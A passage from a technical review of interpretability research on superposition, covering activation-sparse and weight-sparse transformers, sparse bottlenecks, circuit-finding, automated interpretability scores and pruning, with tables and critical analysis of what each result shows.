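A model could also spread a code across several layers. Suppose two successive layers have one on-off neuron each. The first layer's neuron fires in A and B, and the second layer's neuron fires in A and C. The pair is then on-on in A, on-off in B, off-on in C and off-off in D. If each layer favours the two tokens compatible with its neuron's state, only the correct token is favoured by both, and the loss can be arbitrarily close to zero. If one neuron instead fired only in A and the other only in B, the loss would be at least 0.35, because both neurons would be off in C and D. Training on cross-entropy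 therefore favours a code that represents four features with two neurons, even though neither layer uses superposition on its own. Bricken and colleagues do not describe any test for such codes.

### Later results

Bricken and colleagues stopped changing the model and instead analysed ordinary models with sparse autoencoders. They trained the autoencoders with squared error, partly because the cross-entropy argument does not apply to that loss, so a sparsity penalty can still favour separate features. Other researchers kept designing models to be interpretable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists sparse activations, sparse weights and sparse attention among the current approaches.

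A theoretical result suggests that extra width alone may not be enough. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), another survey, describes a proof by Lecomte and colleagues that random starting weights can produce polysemantic neurons even when neurons outnumber features. Some features start out on the same neuron by chance, and a constant fraction of these collisions leave the neuron polysemantic after training. This cause is separate from the one in the cross-entropy argument, which depends on a shortage of neurons.

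Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) present the most direct challenge to the 2023 conclusion in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a wide language model on next-token prediction with eight active neurons per layer and found its neurons much easier to explain than those of dense models. This is consistent with the cross-entropy argument, because the model has many more neurons than a dense model with the same loss and can activate several at once. But the argument also implies that some neurons will still cover several contexts wherever the model has more useful distinctions to make than neurons.

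## A language model with eight active neurons per layer

The Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, but at most eight of them can be active on any token. It is a small language model with five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. The researchers trained it on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. Each MLP layer computes

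MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x)).

Here x is the vector the layer reads from the stream. Each row of V_in contains one neuron's input weights, and each column of V_out is the vector one neuron adds to the stream when it fires. The layer's output is therefore a sum of at most eight fixed vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. The other neurons' activations are exactly zero, so no later step can restore them, unlike the weak activations in softmax linear units.

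Only about 0.1% of the neurons are active at a time, but the weights are dense, so every neuron can read from and write to all 256 dimensions. The attention layers have no sparsity constraint.

### Trading width for sparsity

To measure the cost of sparsity, Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models. These had between 256 and 16,384 neurons per layer, and either 8, 16, 32 or 64 active neurons or no limit. The final loss roughly followed

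loss ≈ 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015),

where K is the number of active neurons and M is the number of neurons divided by 256. According to this formula, going from 64 active neurons to eight raises the loss by about 3%, and a layer about 2.3 times as wide makes up for it. The gap to a fully dense model is larger. A dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer had the same loss as the sparse model with 8,192.

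The researchers suggest that larger interpretable models may be feasible, because mixture-of-experts models already widen their MLP layers by similar factors without a matching rise in computation. The comparison is loose because a mixture-of-experts model skips the calculations for its inactive blocks, while the Sparse Transformer has to compute all 8,192 totals to find the eight largest. The formula also comes from very small models trained on very simple text.

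Extra width also produces dead neurons, which almost never fire. Every 1,000 training steps, the researchers reset any neuron that was active on fewer than five tokens in a million. Even so, 3.5% of the neurons in their main model were dead, as were 22.9% in a model twice as wide with the same limit of eight active neurons per layer. Doubling the width therefore increased the number of working neurons by only about 60%.

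### Readable neurons and small circuits

The main evidence for monosemantic neurons is an automated score called AutoInterp. For each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, GPT-4o-mini described what the passages that activated the neuron most strongly had in common. It then used only that description to judge whether the neuron fired in each of 20 other passages. The neuron fired in half of them, so guessing would score 0.5.

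| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, eight active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Most of the gain comes from sparsity, since the dense model of equal width scored only slightly higher than the dense model of equal loss. The researchers also inspected 20 randomly chosen neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each, such as planning verbs, loud noises or the lesson at the end of a story.

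Many neurons could be polysemantic even with an average of 0.866. The average would be the same if 73% of the neurons had perfect descriptions and the rest had useless ones, or if every description were slightly wrong.

The researchers then looked for small groups of neurons that could produce a prediction on their own. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 98%. With all but 11 neurons set to zero, the model kept more than 95% of that probability. Removing those 11 cut the probability to a fifth, while removing 11 random neurons had almost no effect. For 15 of the 16 prompts tested, a group of at most 50 neurons kept 95% of the probability, and the median size was 12. A ten-token prompt can activate at most 400 neurons across the five layers, so 12 is a small share even of the active ones.

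These circuits contain only MLP neurons. All the attention heads stayed in place, so part of the computation may happen there. The prompts were also easy, since the model gave each correct word a probability of at least 80%.

Some circuits were sufficient but not necessary. After "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to keep 96% of the probability of "mirror", but removing them still left 90%. Removing even a circuit of 20 neurons left 62%. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to redundant pathways. Several neurons may carry the same feature, or attention may supply the word without them.

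### Compressing 8,192 neurons into 1,024

The researchers also used the sparse model to watch polysemantic neurons form. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse model's third MLP layer, a process called distillation, by minimizing the squared difference between the two outputs. The copy ended with a relative squared error of 7.8%. Its width was realistic because a dense model with layers of that width matched the sparse model's loss.

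To find which dense neurons corresponded to each sparse neuron, the researchers averaged the dense neurons' activations over the inputs on which that sparse neuron fired. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the total. Conversely, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of a typical dense neuron's total. One dense neuron combined four unrelated sparse neurons, which fired on "own", "they", "together" and "upon" and promoted different kinds of next word.

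This resembles the codes in which each feature has a small group of shared neurons. Given the layer sizes, the figures of 20 and 150 nearly determine each other, since 8,192 sparse neurons with 20 connections each have 163,840 connections in total, or 160 for each of the 1,024 dense neurons. The figure of 20 is more informative because it means that each sparse neuron's work was concentrated in about 2% of the dense layer.

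The weights had a similar structure. Korznikov and colleagues averaged the weight vectors of the sparse neurons linked to each dense neuron, counting stronger links more. This average had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the dense neuron's weights, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the links.

They also report that sparse neurons that often fire together tend to share dense neurons. Their method would produce some of this overlap anyway. If two sparse neurons fire on the same inputs, averaging over those inputs gives similar results for both, even if separate dense neurons perform their computations.

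The experiment is good evidence that compressing a sparse layer can produce polysemantic neurons. It is weaker evidence that neurons in ordinary models become polysemantic for this reason, because the copy learned from a layer that was already sparse. It also doesn't establish that 1,024 neurons computed 8,192 functions, because the copy only had to match the layer's 256 outputs and could have dropped some functions while still having a low average error.

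### 8,192 directions in 256 dimensions

Each neuron could have one meaning while the stream between layers remains in superposition. Each neuron writes a fixed vector into the 256-dimensional stream, so at most 256 of a layer's 8,192 output vectors can be at right angles to one another. This is a deduction from the dimensions that Korznikov and colleagues report, not a finding they present.

A result called the Welch bound gives the minimum overlap. If we scale N vectors in d dimensions to length one and square the cosine similarity of every pair, counting both orders and each vector with itself, the squares must add up to at least N²/d. Here that is 262,144. The overlaps of vectors with themselves contribute 8,192, which leaves at least 253,952 for about 67 million pairs of different vectors, or an average of 0.0038. At least one pair must therefore have an overlap of

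√((N − d)/(d(N − 1))) = √(7,936/(256 × 8,191)) ≈ 0.06.

Leaving out the dead neurons hardly changes this figure. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) points out that we cannot tell from the bound which pair overlaps or how much harm the overlap does.

To estimate the harm roughly, suppose the vectors point in random directions and all active neurons are equally strong. Reading the stream along an inactive neuron's vector then picks up a false signal of about 0.18 from the eight active neurons, where 1 is the signal of an active neuron. A threshold can remove a signal that small in most cases. However, the stream also keeps what earlier layers wrote. By the fifth MLP layer, it contains up to 32 active vectors out of 32,768, and the typical false signal has doubled to about 0.35, not counting anything attention adds.

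The next MLP layer provides some evidence that the features are also readable, as superposition requires. Each neuron in that layer computes one weighted sum of the same 256 numbers, yet thousands of these neurons respond selectively to different things.

Many selective neurons do not always mean many features, though. A two-dimensional stream that held only a compass bearing could drive 360 neurons, each firing near its own bearing, but we would not say that the stream held 360 features. Loud noises, planning verbs and story endings do not look like values of a single variable, so superposition is the more likely explanation here. The stream may still hold far fewer features than there are neurons. For example, many neurons may write nearly the same vector because they promote the same next word. But the stream avoids superposition altogether only if the later layers use no more than 256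 features.

In sparse recovery, an ideal decoder needs on the order of k log(F/k) dimensions, which is about 55 for k = 8 active features out of F = 8,192. Fixed weighted sums that work for every combination of eight features need up to k² log F, or about 580. Both figures ignore constant factors. With 256 dimensions, a neuron in the next layer can probably read most features on typical inputs, but it isn't guaranteed to always do so.

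Korznikov and colleagues tested how well a sparse autoencoder could find a layer's output vectors from the layer's outputs alone. Conditions were unusually favourable, because each output was a sum of eight vectors from a fixed set of 8,192, and the autoencoder had the same size and sparsity. It reconstructed the outputs with a relative squared error of only 3.8%, but the average cosine similarity between a true vector and the closest learned vector was 0.465, compared with roughly 0.24 for random directions. A transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input, reached an average similarity of 0.709.

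Many sets of directions can therefore describe the same outputs fairly accurately. If we did not know the neurons, we could get the wrong list of features from an autoencoder with low error, which makes it hard to count the features in the stream.

### What the interpretability score can miss

The 0.866 applies only to single MLP neurons. It doesn't cover the eight attention heads in each layer or any feature that consists of several neurons firing together. With eight active neurons, a layer can form many such combinations.

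The score also gives little weight to weak activations. The researchers sampled active passages in proportion to the neuron's activation, so a passage at a tenth of the peak was a tenth as likely to be chosen as one at the peak. TopK removes many weak activations, but some are still among the eight largest on their token. One neuron in the fourth layer fires most strongly on the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before:". At about a tenth of its peak, it fires on "that" in "she heard that her older brother" and on "It" in "It was foolish to throw the telephone away". Other neurons are more consistent. For example, a neuron for lessons responds to "learned a hard lesson" at its peak and to "learned that" when its activation is weak.

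The best data on this question come from features of sparse autoencoders, which may behave differently from neurons. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed people and language models four passages that activated a feature and one that did not, and asked them to find the odd one out. People succeeded 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time with the strongest activations, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was well above chance even with the weakest activations.

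Paulo and Belrose also tested whether the strength of an activation carries meaning. This time all five passages activated the feature, but one much more weakly than the others. A language model identified the weak one up to 51% of the time. They concluded that most of these features could not be both monosemantic and simply on or off. AutoInterp tests only whether a neuron fired, so it cannot detect a neuron that means one thing at low strength and another at high strength.

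A description can also be too broad and still score well. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested whether newly generated text that should activate a feature does so. It found eight autoencoder features with interpretability scores above 0.9 that never fired on such text, although a problem with the test may explain three of them.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), which all three Sparse Transformer authors co-wrote, had already shown that high scores are weak evidence of real features. It tested autoencoders whose output directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. Their features scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 without the restriction. The restriction still left up to 36% of each vector's squared length free to change, so the directions could learn a good deal.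 The problem is also less serious for the Sparse Transformer, because its neurons are parts of the model and removing them changes its predictions. But a score near 0.87 does not establish that each neuron is a single feature.

### Sparse codes for the stream

The Sparse Transformer limits activity inside its MLP layers, while other designs limit the stream or what the layers read from it. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) applied TopK to the vector that passes from one layer to the next, keeping 64 of its 1,024 or 2,048 values in all but the last two layers. In the largest model, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 9.33 to 11.63. Accuracy on an easy set of multiple-choice science questions fell from 64% to 33%, not far above guessing. If every channel had a single meaning, the stream could hold at most 2,048 features, which may partly explain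 the worse results.

In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) instead accept that features will outnumber dimensions and fix the features' directions in advance. Before each MLP layer, a bottleneck replaces the stream's vector with a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list. In the two-level models, the list has 32,768 directions and 48 are active at a time. Of those 48, 16 are single channels of the stream and 32 are dense patterns in which every channel is 1/√d or −1/√d, where d is the number of channels.

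A simple rule produces the patterns, so the model does not have to store them. Each channel uses a fixed subset of the binary digits of a direction's number. The direction's sign in that channel is plus if the subset contains an even number of ones and minus if it contains an odd number. The researchers chose the subsets so that no two directions overlap by more than 2/√d + 1/d, or about 0.06 when d is 1,024. With that many directions, the largest overlap must be at least about 0.03 (the Welch bound), so the largest overlap here is at most about twice the minimum possible.

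This design keeps superposition, but the MLP layer's input is sparse in a non-neuron basis that we can read off exactly. Mack and colleagues stress that only the active directions can influence the layer. This addresses a standard doubt about autoencoders, that the model may never use the features they find.

A fixed direction can still have more than one meaning. Its positive and negative values usually meant unrelated things, so the researchers counted each direction as two features. The model had in effect learned to store features as opposite pairs, as the toy networks did. Even with this correction, the features had an AutoInterp score of 0.796, lower than the 0.859 and 0.891 of two kinds of sparse autoencoder trained on a dense model. The sparse model's features did better in a test of control, where changing a prediction on three standard tasks took fewer edits than with autoencoder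 features.

The model needed 8 to 14 times as much training as a dense model to reach a given loss. The bottleneck constrains only the input to each MLP layer. The neurons inside the layer can all be active and polysemantic, so they can still compute in superposition. Attention still reads the full residual stream. In early experiments, adding a bottleneck before attention gave a similar loss but made features harder to interpret, so the researchers left it out.

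## Transformers trained with almost all weights set to zero

A limit on activity still lets every neuron connect to every channel of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues limited the connections instead, and in November 2025 they described small transformers, trained on Python code, in which almost every weight is exactly zero. Each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others. Gao and colleagues explain in a blog post that they wanted many more neurons with only a few dozen connections each, hoping that such a network would not become tangled.

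### Keeping only the largest weights

Training follows the usual procedure, except that after each update it keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights. The optimiser still updates the zeroed weights, so a weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. The network starts dense, and the number of nonzero weights falls steadily during the first half of training.

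The sparsest models keep about one weight in 1,000. At that density, a neuron that reads a stream of 4,000 channels has four input weights on average. To keep neurons from dying, the researchers required every neuron and attention channel to have at least four nonzero weights. They later doubted this rule. It may keep alive neurons the model doesn't need, which would make randomly chosen neurons look less monosemantic.

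Biases and token encodings are sparse too. The one deliberate exception is a dense table that adjusts the probability of each next token based on the token just before it. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but it is simple to understand, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

Most of the models also have a mild limit on activations: only the largest quarter of the values can be nonzero at each point where a layer reads from the stream, computes or writes back. This is far looser than the limit in the Sparse Transformer, since a layer of 8,192 neurons could have 2,048 active instead of eight. The limit also does not apply to the stream itself. Each write can change only a quarter of the channels, but different layers change different channels, so the sum is rarely zero in any channel. Sparser weights made the stream's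 activity more uneven, with a few channels much larger than the rest.

### Smaller circuits on 20 tasks

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and another is to work out whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. The search removes nodes by fixing them at their average activation. A node can be a neuron, an attention channel, or a single channel that a layer reads or writes. The search stops at a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the correct answer.

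The circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Fixing only a circuit's nodes at their average values severely damaged performance on the task.

The main measure of size was the number of edges, meaning nonzero weights between the remaining nodes, which favors sparse models. A hundred neurons that read from 100 channels have 10,000 edges in a dense model, but only about 100 if one weight in 100 is nonzero and the nodes are a random sample. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, counted nodes instead, in models trained on short stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and only some of them did on the third. Counting edges therefore doesn't fully explain the advantage, although Drori also found that pruned circuits can misrepresent the full model.

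In models of a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made circuits smaller and predictions better, because the model could choose among more possible connections and each neuron had fewer nonzero ones.

### Closing a string

The clearest circuit closes a string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. It has 12 nodes and nine edges, and uses one attention head. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and copies a value from the tokens whose keys match best.

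The first MLP layer reads the encoding of the opening quotation mark and uses two neurons to produce two signals. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a much later layer, the attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. The query at the last token is roughly constant, so the head attends to the opening mark, wherever it is, and copies its type to the end of the text. A positive value makes a closing double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a closing single mark more likely.

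The signal for the type of mark resembles the opposite pairs in the toy networks, because the sign of one number separates two cases. The cases cannot interfere, because a string opens with only one kind of mark. We could count this signal as two features in one dimension or as one feature with two values, and the circuit's behaviour would be the same either way.

The two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the network, of which this circuit uses nine. Gao and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that someone could trace such a circuit from the weights alone, without first choosing a task. Any further functions of these four components would have to enter or leave through the other 32 edges. Only some of the circuit's nodes had exactly one meaning across all the training data. One of the clearest was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative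 inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere.

### Counting brackets and tracking a variable

In another task, the model has to end a row with one closing bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. Three channels of the stream mark each opening bracket. An attention head in layer 2 combines them into one value, averages it over all the tokens so far, and writes the result to channel 1249. The size of that number represents how deeply the list is nested. A head in layer 4 uses it as a query and responds only when it is large enough, which determines whether the model writes one bracket or two.

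This account predicts two mistakes, and the full model makes both. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment raises the average, so the model closes a flat list as if it were nested. A very long nested list lowers the average, so the model treats the list as flat. If two opening brackets each contribute 1, the average falls from 0.1 after 20 tokens to 0.02 after 100. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. These predictions are better evidence than the circuit's size because they concerned prompts the researchers had not used to find the circuit.

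The components of this circuit are much more entangled with the rest of the network. Its six channels have 283 edges. The simplified description also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace this circuit without the task's prompts.

The researchers call the circuit that tracks a variable's type only partly interpretable. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns it a value. When the name appears again, a second head uses the name to find that place and copies the type from there. The seven channels involved have 100 edges.

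The counts are not strictly comparable. According to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the notes that accompany the code, the string circuit comes from an older model with 118 million parameters, trained by a somewhat different method. The other two circuits come from a model with 475 million parameters. The bracket circuit may have more edges because of the model, the task or both.

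### Why few connections might remove superposition

Spreading a concept over several channels uses more weights, which matters when weights are scarce. If one neuron writes a concept to a single channel and ten later neurons read it, that takes 11 weights. If the neuron writes the concept to three channels and every reader uses all three, it takes 33. A model with a fixed number of nonzero weights could use the extra 22 for something else. In the hand-built AND layers, sharing neurons among ANDs also used more weights, though it saved neurons.

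Sparse weights also prevent many accidental effects. In a dense model, every neuron affects every later neuron at least slightly through the stream, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives examples of such connections that are useless or harmful. If each neuron writes to four randomly chosen channels out of 4,000 and each later neuron reads from four, also chosen at random, fewer than one pair in 200 shares a channel. The other pairs cannot interfere directly because no weights connect them.

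Some of the experiments support this reasoning. Gao and colleagues varied both kinds of sparsity and found that models with sparser weights could have more active values before their features became polysemantic. We would have little reason to expect this if sparse weights only made the circuits appear smaller.

The argument is weaker for features that share a channel. When two neurons write to the same channel, every neuron that reads it receives both signals, however few other weights there are. Training also doesn't place connections at random, so many of them could converge on a few channels. Having few weights therefore favors separate features but doesn't guarantee them.

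### What the researchers think remains

Gao and colleagues do not claim to have removed superposition. Some concepts were still spread across several nodes, which they think may be because slight superposition within small groups is useful or because the models were too narrow. If the models were too narrow, concepts should separate better in wider ones. Circuits did shrink as width increased, which is consistent with that explanation, but the researchers report no separate measurement of how many nodes share a concept.

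They also say that weight sparsity may not be enough to untangle superposition completely without other constraints. They mainly suggest combining sparse weights with a mixture of experts. They reason that a model that runs only some of its weights on each token could have more nonzero weights in total before it starts to compute in superposition. This implies that too many nonzero weights would make the model compute in superposition again, but they do not report how many that would take.

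### How much sharing the edge counts allow

With the fan-in limit for sparse codes, we can use these edge counts to calculate a rough upper bound on superposition. If neurons have an average of c inputs and each feature uses s neurons, a layer can hold at most c/s features per neuron. The table applies this limit to the components of the three circuits. The true bounds are lower because the table counts every edge as an input, although some are outputs.

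| Components | Number | Edges | Edges per component | Ceiling if each feature uses 2 | Ceiling if each feature uses 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String circuit | 4 | 41 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Variable-type circuit | 7 | 100 | 14 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Bracket circuit, main channels | 6 | 283 | 47 | 24 | 5 |
| Bracket circuit, parts left out | 59 | 1,217 | 21 | 10 | 2 |

If the string circuit's components are typical of their layers, those layers cannot use codes that spread each feature over ten or more neurons. They could still represent several times as many features as neurons if each feature used only two neurons. The remaining superposition would then be in small groups of nodes, as Gao and colleagues suspect.

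These figures also assume that the components are typical and that each input carries one feature. The components come from circuits that the researchers chose for their apparent simplicity, so they may have fewer edges than average. If each channel of the stream carries five features, a neuron with ten inputs can receive 50, and the limit is five times as high.

The residual stream is a likely place for such sharing. MLP layers usually have four neurons per channel. If each neuron reads from four channels and all matrices have the same density, about 16 neurons per layer write to each channel. After eight layers, 128 neurons have written to it, not counting attention. The stream could then hold at most 64 features per channel if each feature uses two channels, compared with two per neuron if each feature uses two neurons. The real number may be far lower, since many neurons may write the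 same feature. But a limit on the fraction of nonzero weights restricts the neurons' inputs much more than it restricts what accumulates in the stream.

### How rescaling can hide shared features

The researchers simplified their description of the bracket circuit by deleting a few nodes that seemed redundant and multiplying others to compensate. They warn that this can hide superposition.

Suppose two nodes carry the signals d + g and d − g, where d is the depth of a list and g is an unrelated feature. A later neuron adds them and receives 2d. If g never occurs in the task's prompts, we can delete the second node, double the first, and get the same output. The remaining node then appears to represent depth, although both nodes in the full model also carry g. If the two nodes carried a third feature as well, this would be superposition, and the simplified circuit would look the same.

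Channel 1249 might have been in superposition across layers, because attention layers 2 and 3 both write to it. The two writes were closely correlated on both the bracket task and the training data. Gao and colleagues replaced layer 3's write with a linear function of layer 2's write. This raised the loss on ordinary training text by 7 × 10⁻⁴ nats per token, compared with 4 × 10⁻³ when they set layer 3's write to zero. They concluded that the channel was probably not in superposition across layers and that layer 3 mostly amplified what layer 2 had written. One head in layer 3 performs essentially the same computation as layer 2, and another copies layer 2's result.

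The replacement prevents about 82% of the damage, so most of what layer 3 writes is redundant. The remaining 18% could be noise or a slight curve in the relationship, but it could also come from a rare feature. If the loss rose by 0.7 on one token in 1,000 and stayed the same on the others, the average increase would be 7 × 10⁻⁴. A similar test on channel 1079, where the final MLP layer seemed redundant, left about 22% of the damage.

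The test would also miss a second feature that both layers write in the same proportions. If each layer wrote d + g, a linear function of one would match the other perfectly, even though the channel would carry both features. The result therefore supports the claim that the two layers do the same thing, but is weaker evidence that channel 1249 has only one meaning.

### Replacing magnitudes with two values

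The list-depth signal means different things at different magnitudes. Gao and colleagues tested how common this is by making every node in a circuit binary. They replaced each node's activation with the closer of two values, which they learned using smooth curves that they gradually sharpened into steps. If the task loss stays low, the circuit does not need finer differences in magnitude.

Many circuits passed this test, though the results were noisy. Wider models with the same number of nonzero weights tended to do better. Adding nonzero weights at a fixed model size also helped, but it made the circuits larger, so it improved one measure of interpretability and worsened the other. One possible reason is that a network with few connections has to send more information through each of them, but the researchers did not test this.

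Some nodes that could not become binary were still easy to understand. The depth signal has three levels, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Certain attention keys grow steadily through the text, which makes heads attend more to recent tokens. Neither is evidence of superposition, because each signal's magnitude tracks a single quantity, list depth or position in the text. A network could instead use different magnitudes of one neuron for unrelated features, as in the code that distinguishes three features by the values 1, 2 and 3.

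Passing the test is also limited evidence that a node is monosemantic, because the test covers only the task's prompts. A node could be cleanly on or off when the model closes strings but represent something else in the rest of the training data.

### Explaining single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether a short description could predict when a single weight matters anywhere in text like the training data, not just on chosen tasks. They tested one of Gao and colleagues' models, a sparse model and a dense model from Drori, and Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model.

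They set each weight to zero in turn and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. They showed those passages to another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions. Each function takes a token and its surroundings and returns true if the weight should matter there. One successful function returns true on the words "import" and "from".

To score a function, they first removed the weight everywhere except where the function returned true. The recovery is the share of the lost performance that this restores. They then did the reverse, keeping the weight only where the function returned false. The recovery in this second case is called the inverse, and it should be near zero. The score is

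min(recovery, 1 − inverse),

and a weight passed if its best function scored at least 0.75. The function also had to return false on at least half of all tokens. Otherwise, a function that always returned true would have a perfect recovery. Choosing tokens at random gives a score of no more than about 0.5.

The strictest version of the test scored each function on ten further samples of text and required the average to pass reliably.

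| Model | Passed on the text used to write the function | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages cover only nonzero weights in MLP layers. An earlier abstract of the work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reported the figures for one new sample, 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The stricter test lowers all the rates but widens the gap between sparse and dense models. In Drori's two models, which share an architecture, the ratio grows from about two to more than six.

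Part of the gap could arise because a single weight in a dense model usually has a tiny effect that is hard to measure. But the sparse models still did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size. The four models ranked in the same order when other language models wrote the functions, although the rates changed by up to 30 percentage points.

Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still failed, possibly because the functions are too limited. They test for specific tokens and cannot easily express grammar or meaning. One weight in the string circuit scored −0.98 with functions that used only the current token, and 0.83 with functions that also used the previous eight. The reported rates are therefore a lower bound on how many weights have a simple explanation of this kind.

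A weight that passes may not have a single meaning either. The prompt called for functions that covered the affected passages, even inelegantly, and a common kind of function just checks for a list of tokens. One checks whether the token is "th", "ode" or "b", which look more like unrelated cases than a concept. A weight that serves three unrelated features could pass with such a list if each feature depends on a particular token.

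### One neuron, several roles

The same method can break a single neuron's computation into parts. One neuron in the model of Gao and colleagues responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The functions for these weights pick out different kinds of number, such as those with one, two or three digits. The neuron's one broad meaning appears to be made up of these narrower ones. If every neuron in its layer had nine inputs, each input carried a single feature, and each feature used two neurons, the layer could hold at most 4.5 features per neuron.

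A neuron in Drori's sparse model is less tidy. It responds most strongly to verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced", and has 86 nonzero input weights, so the same ceiling would be 43. However, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could measure an effect for only the top 20, which would lower it to ten. They sorted these 20 into five roles:

- Six weights raise the activation on verbs of speech.
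- Three lower it on verbs of thought, such as "believed".
- One lowers it on "would" and "could".
- Seven respond to commas and full stops.
- Three respond to specific patterns, such as "called out".

The neuron's negative weights may correct for interference caused by superposition in its inputs. The researchers suggest that verbs of thought share part of their representation with verbs of speech, so the neuron needs these weights to tell them apart. Neurons in the absolute-value networks cancelled the effects of shared directions in a similar way. If this neuron does so too, someone who looked only at its strongest activations would miss the correction and see a clean detector of speech verbs. But the representations may overlap simply because the verbs have related meanings, and the study did not test whether they overlap more than those meanings would explain.

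A description of when a weight matters also leaves out what the weight contributes to the computation, as the researchers acknowledge. To show that the speech-verb neuron computes only one function, someone would need to follow its output into later layers.

### The cost of testing wider models

Testing whether superposition would disappear in much wider models is hard, because weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Modern chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else, so skipping scattered zeros saves little time unless more than 99% of the weights are zero. Training also has to compute gradients for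 the zeroed weights to decide which should become nonzero again. Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce models that rival the best dense ones.

As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Before each layer, a "bridge" translates the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's channels and back, and the training objective favors matching predictions when activations pass from one model to the other. In a test with four-layer models, they changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type from double to single. When they translated this change into the dense model, its probability of producing a single closing mark rose steeply. The effect was weaker in a second test, which used a channel for lines that should end in a colon.

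The first result suggests that a direction across many channels of the dense model has the same function as one channel of the sparse model. With more such pairs, researchers could use a sparse model as a list of features to look for in a dense one. Features that still share a channel in the sparse model would also share an entry on the list, because a channel with two meanings would translate into a direction with two meanings.

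## Pruned networks and what pruning leaves out

Another way to get a weight-sparse model, which takes less compute, is to train a dense one and then delete many of its weights. Engineers call this pruning and have long used it to make models smaller. Interpretability researchers also use the word for removing nodes from a trained model until only the part needed for one task is left. They treat that part as an explanation of the original model, not as a new model.

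### Deleting weights from a vision model

*Sparse but not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether deleting weights makes a model easier to interpret. The model was DeiT-III B/16, a transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Wanda, a pruning method, scored each weight by its size multiplied by the typical strength of its input, then deleted the lowest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of each neuron's input weights. A short round of fine-tuning repaired some of the damage. Accuracy was 83.7% for the dense model, 80.4% with 70% of the weights deleted, and 61.5% with 90% deleted, so the study concentrated on 70%.

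For each of 100 categories, Zhang searched for a small set of nodes that could still separate that category from the rest, with every other node fixed at its average. The circuits in the sparsest model had about 2.5 times fewer edges than those in the dense model, but they used a larger share of the nodes.

| Weights deleted | Nodes in the circuit | Edges in the circuit | Node share × share of weights left |
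|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 32.4% | 29.0% |
| 10% | 36.4% | 34.2% | 32.8% |
| 30% | 36.4% | 26.9% | 25.5% |
| 50% | 37.8% | 19.9% | 18.9% |
| 70% | 41.6% | 12.9% | 12.5% |

The last column, a simple calculation from the other figures, nearly matches the edge counts. The circuits have fewer edges because the whole model has fewer edges. Zhang makes a similar point and warns against treating the lower edge counts as a gain in interpretability.

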